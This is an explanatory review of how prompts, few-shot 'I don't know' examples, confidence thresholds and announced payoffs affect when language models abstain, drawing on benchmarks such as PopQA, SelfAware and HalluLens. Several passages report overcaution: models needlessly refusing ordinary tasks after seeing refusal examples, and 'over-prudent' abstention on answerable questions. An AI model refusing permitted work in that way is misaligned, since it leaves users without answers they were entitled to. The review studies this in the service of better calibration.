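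Precision can stay nearly stable even when needless abstentions rise sharply. Suppose a prompt raises a model's abstentions from 50 to 70 on 100 unanswerable questions, and from 5 to 10 on 100 answerable ones. Precision falls only from 91% to 87.5%, although the model withholds twice as many answers it should have given.

The automatic judge may also have inflated both recall and precision. Its instructions included the label saying whether abstention was appropriate, along with a warning that the label might be unreliable, and it may still have followed the label in borderline cases. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies.

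The developers recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, which they describe as an inability to reason about uncertainty. One of their example questions is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. The model s1.1 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the question didn't give the ladder's length. It then tried several lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice options anyway.

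This example doesn't entirely support their pessimism. The model identified what was missing but answered anyway, a failure that clear permission to abstain might well correct. A prompt would help much less when the model doesn't identify the gap at all. The experiment measured only how often models abstained, so we can't tell which of these failures the system prompt reduced.

### Why does one sentence produce such different coverage?

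The spread extends beyond small or old models. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gave eleven models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, multiple-choice questions without the correct option and a prompt that allowed them to answer "none". Depending on the model, they chose a false option 12% to 97.5% of the time. The paper reports no results without this permission, so the range combines the effect of the wording with how often each model would choose a false option anyway.

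Differences in how much the models know explain only part of the spread in coverage. If each model in the PopQA test had answered exactly the questions it got right under the plain prompt, coverage would have been about 45% for GPT-5 mini, 56% for Gemini and 31% for Llama. It was actually 29%, 70% and 0.2%. Gemini's accuracy under the plain prompt was only 10 points higher than GPT-5 mini's, but its coverage was 41 points higher. Gemini's coverage also changed little with difficulty. Its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was half as high as on PopQA, yet its coverage fell only from 70% to 62%.

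Models also differ in how often they abstain without any instruction. In figures collected in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions on the original SimpleQA test and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75%. An instruction can't increase abstention as much in a model that already declines most questions. But these differences can't explain the results above, because all three models in the PopQA test answered at least 96% of the questions under the plain prompt. Similarly, OLMo 2 32B, Granite and Phi-4 each abstained on 6% of Moon's questions without the added line, and on 90%, 32% and 18% respectively with it.

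A better explanation is that the instruction gives no threshold, so each model has to infer one. Even if two models used the same cut-off, it could withhold very different shares of their answers. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's confidence scores for its answers were spread over much of the range, while those of the older GPT-4o mini mostly fell between 0.9 and 1.0, including for many wrong answers. A cut-off of 0.8 would withhold a large share of GPT-5 mini's answers and hardly any of GPT-4o mini's. This explanation is plausible but not established, because a model's decision to abstain may not depend on the scores it states.

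How a model interprets the instruction also depends on the rest of the prompt. GPT-5 mini answered 85% of PopQA questions, rather than 29%, when a prompt with nearly the same "truly don't know" condition also asked for a confidence score and stated the points for right and wrong answers.

Llama may have abstained on almost every question because of the prompt's reply format rather than because it was uncertain. The format had one line for the answer and another for a best guess, to be used only after "I don't know". A small model that tends to fill in every line would have to abstain on the first to use the second. Testing the same instruction without the request for a guess would show whether the format caused the abstentions.

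## Do examples of "I don't know" in the prompt help?

Few-shot examples are sample questions and replies that a developer places in the prompt before the real question. They can convey things that are hard to put into an instruction. An example with the reply "I don't know" shows the model exactly what an abstention should look like. Several examples together also suggest roughly how often to abstain, and the differences between the questions that are answered and those that aren't may indicate which kinds of question the model should answer.

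*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) used prompts with examples of "I don't know" to extract facts from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Each query names a subject and a property. A shortened version of the prompt has two queries with answers and two with abstentions, followed by the query the model must complete.

| Query | Reply |
|---|---|
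| Heinrich Peters, occupation | Don't know |
| Monte Cremasco, country | Italy |
| Ferydoon Zandi, place of birth | Don't know |
| Hans Ertl, sport | mountaineering |
| Queen Elizabeth II, date of death | (left for the model) |

The prompt contains no rule about uncertainty, so the model has to infer one from the examples.

### The examples have to fit the model

Zandi's birthplace is on record, but the answer in the example is "Don't know" because text-davinci-002 got the question wrong. For a model that knows the birthplace, the same example would demonstrate abstaining from a question it can answer. One of the paper's prompts correctly lists Kirsti Hjort as the mother of the cellist Kristin von der Goltz, while another has "Don't know" as the answer to the same question, based on what text-davinci-002 could recall.

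A developer who writes examples by hand will probably pick questions that look obscure for the "I don't know" replies. The model may then learn to abstain on obscure names, even those it knows about, and to answer anything about a celebrity. Cohen, Geva and colleagues partly avoided this by using questions the model had got wrong for the "I don't know" examples and questions it had got right for the answered ones. Their full prompt has five of each. All five abstentions concern little-known subjects, but so do three of the five answers, so obscurity alone doesn't predict which questions get "I don't know".

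One wrong reply is weak evidence that a model doesn't know something, though. Sampling ten replies to each question, as Cheng and colleagues did to label questions, would give more reliable examples but would take more compute. Either way, the developer needs questions with known answers and has to repeat the selection for each new model.

The problem doesn't arise when the model should abstain by topic, because those abstentions are right whatever the model knows. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) used three examples of abstaining and three of answering to stop models discussing subjects such as rivers.

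In a test on 20 subjects, including Alan Turing and the Philippines, the "Don't know" examples raised the average share of extracted facts that were true from 77.5% to 82.9%. The average number of verified facts per subject fell from 12.5 to 10.2. These averages imply about 1.5 fewer false facts and 2.3 fewer true ones per subject. Withholding facts at random until the same number of true ones were lost would have removed only about 0.7 false ones, so the abstentions were somewhat selective. But results varied widely between subjects, and the comparison prompt had eight examples instead of ten. The experiment also didn't test an instruction alone, so it can't show whether adding examples works better.

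### SelfAware

The best-known early comparison of instructions and examples is Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They built SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones, and compared three forms of prompt:

- The direct form contained only the question.
- The instruction form said it was appropriate to reply "The answer is unknown" to an unanswerable or unknowable question.
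- The example form had no instruction. It gave three answerable and three unanswerable questions with handwritten replies, each of which explained its reasoning before the conclusion.

Both the instruction and the examples raised the F1 scores of the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, and the examples helped most. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here for identifying unanswerable questions. For davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, the paper reports a 27.96% improvement over the direct form.

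A model that answered "unknown" to every SelfAware question would have an F1 of 47%. So if davinci rarely expressed doubt under the direct form, much of its gain could come from abstaining more often.

The scoring also favours replies worded like the examples in the prompts. To detect uncertainty automatically, Yin and colleagues measured how closely each reply resembled 16 reference sentences, including "The answer is unknown." Every abstaining example in the prompts ended with nearly the same words. In a check on 100 replies to the direct form, the detector missed 15% of those that people had judged uncertain. It would rarely miss a reply that copied the examples, so some of the improvement may come from models wording the same doubt in a way that is easier to detect.

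SelfAware's unanswerable questions are also fairly easy to recognise, because they concern topics like the future, personal taste or unsettled science. A model could do well by matching topics. For instance, one handwritten example is about the nearest extraterrestrial civilisation, and one test question is whether we are alone in the universe.

F1 also counts any abstention on an answerable question as a mistake, even though, with the instruction, text-davinci-001 answered only 10.61% of these questions correctly and GPT-4 42.64%. A model that abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong would therefore score badly.

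### Examples taken from the model's own errors

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) ran a better test for unknown questions in *LM vs LM*, a paper mainly about having one model cross-examine another. As baselines, they compared a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure with a prompt containing both answered examples and "Don't know" examples. They picked the "Don't know" examples at random from questions the same model had got wrong. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset and judged each abstention by whether the model's original answer was right. This makes it possible to tell whether the model was declining the questions it had got wrong or just declining more often.

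The table covers text-davinci-003 (a later, instruction-tuned GPT-3 model) and LLaMA-7B (a small base model from Meta). All figures are calculated from the paper's results. Risk is measured on the original answers that each prompt left in place.

| Model and questions | Coverage: instruction | Coverage: examples | Risk: instruction | Risk: examples | Informedness: instruction | Informedness: examples |
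|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 75% | 82% | 19% | 16% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 63% | 59% | 43% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 60% | 72% | 59% | 48% | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | 73% | 54% | 48% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 88% | 47% | 66% | 66% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, PopQA | 81% | 44% | 77% | 86% | −0.08 | −0.25 |

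For GPT-3, the examples clearly made the model better at withholding wrong answers rather than correct ones. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the model answered more questions with the examples than with the instruction and still had a lower risk. On PopQA, it withheld almost the same share of its wrong answers with either prompt, about 38%, but it also withheld 44% of its correct answers with the instruction and only 14% with the examples. On Natural Questions, coverage was four points lower with the examples, but risk was 36%, compared with 43% with the instruction. Randomly dropping four points of the answers given with the instruction would have left the risk at 43%.

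LLaMA-7B mostly just abstained more often. On Natural Questions, 66.2% of the answers it withheld were wrong, the same as its error rate on the whole set, so its choice of which answers to withhold was no better than random. On PopQA it was worse than random, because it withheld three quarters of its correct answers and only half of its wrong ones.

The paper's F1 score hides this failure. On Natural Questions, LLaMA's F1 for detecting errors rose from 20.4% with the instruction to 59.1% with the examples, almost entirely because it abstained more often. GPT-3's F1 on the same questions rose from 52.0% to 63.2%, so a reader who saw only F1 would conclude that the examples helped LLaMA far more.

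The experiment can't show why the method worked on GPT-3 but not on the other model, because GPT-3 was both larger and instruction-tuned. The third model, ChatGPT, was also instruction-tuned, but Cohen, Hamri and colleagues observed that it often misunderstood the task when given examples, so they reported no results for it. The successful GPT-3 result comes from a 2022 model and compares one set of examples with one wording of the instruction. A better instruction might have closed part of the gap.

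### Results from 2026

The broadest recent test found almost no effect. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, gave multiple-choice medical questions to models ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4.1. They compared prompts without examples to prompts with four examples similar in meaning to the question. The examples improved accuracy slightly, but the researchers call the gains in abstention negligible.

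The Qwen models had plenty of room to abstain more often. Human annotators who reviewed their replies judged that abstention was appropriate for 38 of 49 questions from which the researchers had removed a key detail, but the models abstained on only five of those 38.

How the study built its examples partly explains the weak result. For complete questions, every example offered an "Abstain" option but none chose it, which implied that abstaining was never correct. For incomplete questions, half the questions in the example pool were missing a detail. A random half of those had "Abstain" as the answer, and the rest kept their original answer. On average, then, a quarter of the examples abstained, and if similarity had no bearing on the labels, about a third of the prompts (0.75^4) would have contained no abstentions.

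A model therefore saw incomplete questions paired at random with either an abstention or a confident diagnosis. The prompt without examples also asked the model to make its "best effort" to select the correct answer. The study is good evidence that adding examples isn't enough by itself, but weak evidence about whether examples help when they match what a model knows.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared sets of examples on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using questions about dates and periods that came with a supporting passage. "Negative" examples, which encouraged the reply "No Answer", made the model abstain more often, both correctly and mistakenly, and the paper calls it "over-prudent". "Positive" examples had almost the same effect as a mixture of the two kinds, and also led to some abstentions on the easier questions. These results come from one very small model, and questions with a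 supporting passage depend less on memory than those in PopQA.

Combining an explicit policy with examples seems to increase abstention more than either method alone. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested two models that control robots and should decline a command if, for example, it rests on something false. With the default prompt, the models abstained 18.2% and 15.4% of the time. Both abstained most often when the prompt included an explicit policy and one abstaining example for each category of problem. But these rates don't show whether the models also declined commands they should have carried out.

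### How many examples, and in what proportion?

There is little evidence on this question. The clearest figures on how the number of examples matters concern safety refusals, which may not behave like abstentions. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) put between 0 and 20 examples of refusals before ordinary tasks and measured how often models needlessly refused those tasks. The table shows four of the seven models.

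| Model | No examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

A single example refusal had little effect. Five produced most of the increase in the two Llama models, while Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly changed even with 20. Because all the examples were refusals, the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of having no answered examples.

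None of these studies varies the share of abstaining examples while keeping everything else fixed. If a model tends to abstain about as often as the examples do, an even split would suit GPT-3 on Natural Questions, where half its answers were wrong, but would encourage too much abstention on TriviaQA, where only a quarter were wrong. Machcha and colleagues tried one to five examples in a preliminary test, but they chose four based on accuracy and a measure of uncertainty, not abstention.

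The effect of the examples' order is also untested. The ten-example prompt for text-davinci-002 ends with two abstentions in a row, which might be enough to make the model abstain more if it tends to continue recent patterns. Shuffling the ten examples would be an easy way to test this.

The choice of answered examples also matters. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) sorted example questions by whether the model could answer them, and included the correct answer with every question. Using only questions the model couldn't answer lowered its performance on three datasets, possibly because they encouraged it to invent answers instead of recalling them. A mixture of known and unknown questions worked best. None of the examples gave "I don't know" as the answer, so the best mixture may be different when the model has that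 option.

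## Do confidence scores and announced penalties improve on a bare instruction?

Neither a bare instruction nor a set of examples specifies how sure a model must be before it answers. The prompt can state a minimum confidence, such as 75%, or announce points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which the model could work out the minimum. The points discussed here are only text in the prompt, and the model isn't actually rewarded for earning them.

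### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a prompt offers +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. That is more than the 0.4 for abstaining only if p is above 0.7, so the model should answer only then. At 60% confidence, for example, answering earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

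The same reasoning works for any three payoffs:

break-even confidence = (abstention − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives this formula and notes that rescaling the payoffs does not change the break-even point. A prompt offering +1,000, −1,000 and +400 therefore also has a break-even point of 70% confidence.

A developer who already has a threshold t in mind can work backwards. In its 2025 preprint, OpenAI proposed giving one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The preprint prints 2 points for 75%, which would actually set the threshold at 67%.)

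For their later experiments, Kalai and colleagues switched to an equivalent rule that they considered easier to understand. A right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t. If t is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### The three parts of I-CALM

I-CALM, the prompt that Zong and colleagues developed, adds three things to the bare instruction:

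- a request for the model's confidence in its answer, as a number between 0 and 1
- the payoffs +1, −1 and +0.4
- five norms of honest assertion, placed in the system prompt, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

The prompt keeps the condition "If you truly don't know" and doesn't state the 70% threshold, so the model has to derive it. The reply format also puts the answer before the confidence score, so a model that follows this format answers or abstains before it writes the score.

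Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last row is the bare instruction from the earlier comparison.

| Prompt | Coverage | Risk | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without norms | 69% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Bare instruction | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |

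Payoffs and norms both made the model abstain more, while asking for a confidence score made it abstain much less. This may be because a score lets the model express doubt by giving an answer with a low score instead of abstaining.

Without that request, adding the payoffs and norms made GPT-5 mini's results worse. It gave about 185 right answers and 65 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, compared with 226 right and 64 wrong under the bare instruction.

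Combining the norms seems to add little. With the payoffs and confidence request in place, the norm about evidence alone reduced risk from 41.8% to 36.5%, while all five norms together reduced it to 35.5%. The reported scores imply that coverage was about 56% in both cases, so the other four norms lowered risk by about one percentage point at similar coverage.

The rise in informedness from 0.33 or 0.38 to 0.44 doesn't by itself show that the full prompt makes the model better at choosing which answers to withhold. Informedness is zero when a model answers everything or nothing, so it tends to be highest in between, and the full prompt's coverage is nearest the middle. When Zong and colleagues plotted risk against abstention for all their GPT-5 mini prompts, the points fell close to a single curve. This suggests that the prompt's parts mostly affect how often the model abstains.

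### I-CALM against a simple ranking

A simpler way to use confidence is to release only the answers with the highest stated confidence, so that the model doesn't decide whether to answer. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with this method at the same share of questions answered.

| Questions and model | Coverage | Risk: I-CALM | Risk: ranking | Informedness: I-CALM | Informedness: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
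| PopQA, GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| PopQA, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| PopQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, GPT-5 mini | 74% | 87.1% | 84.6% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.06 |

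On PopQA, where the margins of error on risk are about one point, ranking was better for GPT-5 mini, I-CALM was better for Llama, and Gemini's results were too close to separate. On SimpleQA-Verified, the margins are two to four points, and none of the differences in risk is clear. Zong and colleagues also ranked Llama's PopQA answers by the probability the model had assigned to the words in each answer. This did worse than either method, with a risk of 60.5%.

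The paper's main result is that I-CALM improves informedness by 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. This averages changes of −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so it mostly reflects Llama, the oldest and weakest model. Some of Llama's gain may also come from worse guesses after it abstains, which make its abstentions look better justified. Counting those guesses, Llama got about 27% of the questions right under I-CALM and 30% under the prompt used for ranking. The drop in risk from 57.1% to 51.5% is better evidence of an improvement because it doesn't depend on those guesses.

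I-CALM's gain over the bare instruction is even less clear. With Gemini on PopQA, the bare instruction had a risk of 32.5% and coverage within a fraction of a point of I-CALM's, so the three extra parts lowered risk by 0.3 points. With GPT-5 mini, I-CALM gave 138 more right answers per 1,000 questions than the bare instruction but also 136 more wrong ones. Only Llama clearly benefited, because it answered almost no questions under the bare instruction. With I-CALM it answered 45% of them, although more than half of those answers were wrong.

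Zong and colleagues also tested whether the effect carries over to other models and questions, using five models on PopQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA-Verified. I-CALM had the highest informedness in 14 of the 15 model-dataset pairs. It was compared with versions of the same prompt that had parts removed, and the share of questions answered varied between versions. The results therefore show that the parts of the prompt have a similar effect across the models, but they provide little evidence on whether the full prompt beats ranking or a bare instruction.

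### Do models follow the arithmetic?

A model that followed the payoffs would change its behaviour whenever the break-even confidence changed. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs, using the prompt without norms. The break-even figures below are calculated from the formula, and the coverage figures from the other rates the paper reports.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence | Coverage | Risk |
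|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | none | 43% | 28.5% |

The model abstained on a quarter of the questions even when a right answer earned 100 points, a reward that should have led it to answer nearly all of them. It answered no fewer questions when each error carried a 100-point penalty, although it should then have answered only when almost certain, and it lost about 42 points per answer on average.

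The last row is the clearest test because no answer is worth giving. The formula gives a break-even confidence of 2,050%, and even an answer certain to be correct earns 1 point, while "I don't know" earns 40. Offering the 40 points reduced coverage by 26 percentage points and risk by 13, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions.

An honest model might reasonably behave this way. The prompt still includes the instruction to say "I don't know" if the model truly doesn't know, so a model that knows the answer would have to misreport its own knowledge to earn the 40 points. If that explains the behaviour, though, the payoffs can't override the vague condition they were supposed to make precise.

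Smaller changes had almost no effect. The next table shows coverage on PopQA when the penalty for an error was one point and only the reward for abstaining varied.

| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini with norms | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 85% | not tested | 68% | not tested |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 59% | 62% | 55% |
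| 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 56% | 62% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 60% | 61% | 54% |

Adding a reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 points. Quadrupling the reward lowered coverage by only four more points, and with the norms in place it raised coverage slightly. The models responded to the presence of a reward but hardly at all to its size.

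Even the four-point fall may be due to incidental wording. Zong and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the break-even confidence, yet GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM ranged from 51% to 58% across the four scales. They interpret these small differences as a sign that the model responds to relative payoffs, but a model unaffected by the payoffs would give the same result.

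GPT-5 mini's confidence scores covered much of the range between 60% and 90% when the prompt offered no reward for abstaining. If they had almost never fallen in that range, its flat coverage would have been consistent with following the instruction.

Under I-CALM, the models also answered more often on harder questions. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA but 74% of the harder SimpleQA-Verified, where 87% of its answers were wrong. The share Gemini answered rose from 71% to 83%. With the bare instruction, GPT-5 mini answered the harder questions less often, as it should, dropping from 29% to 16%.

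GPT-5 mini earned about 338 points per 1,000 PopQA questions with I-CALM, scored by the payoffs I-CALM announces. Under the same payoffs, it would have earned 400 by saying "I don't know" to every question and about 446 with the bare instruction, which mentions no points.

### Stated thresholds and other penalties

These models may have done poorly because they had to derive the threshold from the payoffs. Moon removed that step by using the rule from Kalai and colleagues, which states the threshold as a percentage. The table shows the average abstention rate of his twelve versions of small open models, with and without the line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

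| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating any threshold increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase it further. With the rule alone, abstention fell by about five points. With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it could rise little. In four other open models, abstention with that line stayed between 38% and 66% at every threshold, which left room for an increase, but it rose by no more than 3.4 points.

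Averages could hide sensible decisions on individual questions, so Moon also looked for contradictions. A model that declines a question when it needs 50% confidence shouldn't answer the same question when it needs 90%. Across five thresholds, the versions made this mistake on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst made it on 40%.

The wording of the 75% rule affected abstention far more than the number did. Three wordings set the same threshold. "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", followed by an instruction to abstain otherwise, led to 10% abstention, a three-point penalty for errors led to 24%, and an offer of 0.75 points for "I don't know" led to 35%. Plain permission to say "I don't know", with no number, led to 55%.

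A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, added the threshold rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model following the rule would give an answer with an 80% chance of being right under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. The twelve versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly as the rule requires.

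The models applied the rule a little better when Moon left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, with the average rising to 0.18. Some of them also gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the probability he supplied, which makes the low score harder to interpret. Two other models, Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31), did better with the supplied probability. Yet when they judged their own answers in the "I abstain" format, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by about three points.

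These are mostly small models, and larger ones respond more to a stated threshold. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested all abstained more as the threshold rose. He also describes work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which large models did the same, but started from the wrong abstention rate. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when told that 10% confidence was enough to answer.

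Studies of announced penalties had similar results. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested eleven leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties as high as 100 points for an error. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. According to Moon, such penalties changed abstention only partly. In RiskEval (2026), which Moon also describes, models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty, but filtering their answers afterwards by stated confidence improved the results.

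In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), Moon removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and offered +4 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and between −0.5 and −2 for an error. Moon reports that an explicit instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. The payoffs may partly explain this, because answering had a higher expected score than abstaining once a model's confidence exceeded only 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that didn't realise the right option was missing could therefore weigh the payoffs correctly and still guess.

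### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model won't apply a confidence threshold, the developer's software can apply one to the model's scores, but those scores may not match its accuracy. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on PopQA differed from its accuracy by nearly 40 points on average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap was about 13 points in biology and 46 in law, so a 70% cut-off that is moderately strict in biology would be nearly meaningless in law.

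Confidence scores can rank answers even if the percentages are inaccurate, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The developer can then move the cut-off until the model answers the desired share of questions. Neither rewording the request four ways nor changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100 changed the quality of GPT-4o mini's scores much. The scores therefore look less sensitive to wording than the decision to abstain.

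A developer who wants to keep risk at a particular level needs questions with known answers to find the right cut-off. To do this, Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". He then used questions with known answers to convert that probability into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and released only the answers whose estimate was above the cut-off.

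| Threshold | Coverage: outside the model | Accuracy of answers | Coverage: "I abstain" prompt | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

Here coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should. The outside threshold scored clearly better at 50%, mainly because it let through far more answers. When Moon kept the same number of answers under both methods, he found no clear difference in accuracy.

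The conversion has to suit the questions being asked. With labels from TriviaQA, the method answered 29% of PopQA questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. With labels from PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the prompt at the 50% threshold. The method also needs an extra query for every answer.

Announced payoffs give a developer a few rough settings for coverage. GPT-5 mini's coverage can be 85%, 69% or 56% depending on which parts the prompt contains, and a developer can test each version on sample questions to find the one closest to what they want. Changing the numbers inside the prompt doesn't give finer control. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly models follow instructions, describes the same difficulty with requests such as "Keep it short".

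Ranking answers by stated confidence is therefore the more useful baseline for more demanding methods. It works with any model that can output a confidence number, and a researcher can adjust the confidence cutoff to match the other method's coverage.

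## Where does the instruction fail?

A model told to answer only when certain can still give wrong answers, and can decline questions it would have answered correctly. How often it does either depends heavily on the kind of question.

### Invented and half-remembered subjects

The instruction works best on questions about things that don't exist. Cheng and colleagues tested their version on 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, a dataset of artificial entities created by altering the attributes of real ones. Llama-2-7b-chat declined 92% of these questions. Given the same instruction, it declined only about 54% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer (29.6 of 55.0 percentage points) and 55% of those from Natural Questions (41.7 of 75.4).

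Part of the gap comes from the labels. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule, a model can still get an "unknown" question right, so it probably answered some of them correctly. Nobody can give a right answer about an ALCUNA entity. Under the same instruction, the model still answered 37% of all the TriviaQA questions correctly, so it wasn't simply declining everything.

More recently, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as pieces from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled with the real ones,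 for both artworks and papers. The test was small, with 50 questions of each type.

Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real items put a model in a "dangerous middle zone" because they leave a slight trace in the training data, while invented items leave no consistent trace. A few mentions of a painter might be enough for a model to learn the painter's country and usual materials, but not the size of a particular canvas. The model can then produce a specific, plausible answer that might be right. An instruction that begins "if you don't know" only helps if the model can detect which details it hasn't learned.

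Recent open models still often answer questions about real subjects wrongly instead of declining. *HalluLens* (2025) is a benchmark that tests models separately on real and non-existent entities. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that released models with 8 billion parameters wrongly answered about 72% of all the benchmark's questions about real entities and declined at most 13%. Models with 70 billion parameters wrongly answered 54% to 60% of them and declined 17% to 19%. The Apertus developers saw no improvement on these questions, and they say that reducing the errors without causing too many refusals is an open problem.

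Models don't always abstain when asked about invented names, though. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 such names by recombining parts of real ones, such as the scientific term "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that had no match in over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They tested six open models, and the share of questions a model answered instead of abstaining ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Names made of familiar parts may give a model something to guess from, which would fit Fan and colleagues' explanation.

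Jung and Gonen also found that abstention rates on invented names correlated more strongly with rates on rare real names (0.755) than with rates on common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when researchers study how models behave. This is consistent with the gap between invented and obscure items, because the correlation shows only that models and prompts with more abstention on one kind of name tend to have more on the other. The abstention rate could still be much lower for rare names.

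These newer tests did not include an abstention instruction, so the evidence on how the instruction handles the contrast still comes mostly from one small, old model.

### Questions that presume something false

A question like "Where was entermolecule chemistry discovered?" assumes that the field exists. Jung and Gonen compared such questions with direct ones about whether the term exists. The table shows how often models failed to abstain on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

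| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |

GPT-OSS almost always recognised that a term didn't exist when asked directly, yet it answered 73% of the questions about invented places. A developer could prevent many of this model's errors by first asking it whether the subject exists. The same check would help less with Gemini 2.5 Pro on invented events, works and places, where it failed on 29% of both direct questions and questions about meaning.

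Telling a model to abstain when unsure may not prompt it to check a question for false assumptions, because a question that asks for a place or a date directs the model towards finding one. The system prompt in *AbstentionBench* at least makes the check explicit by listing false assumptions among the reasons to abstain.

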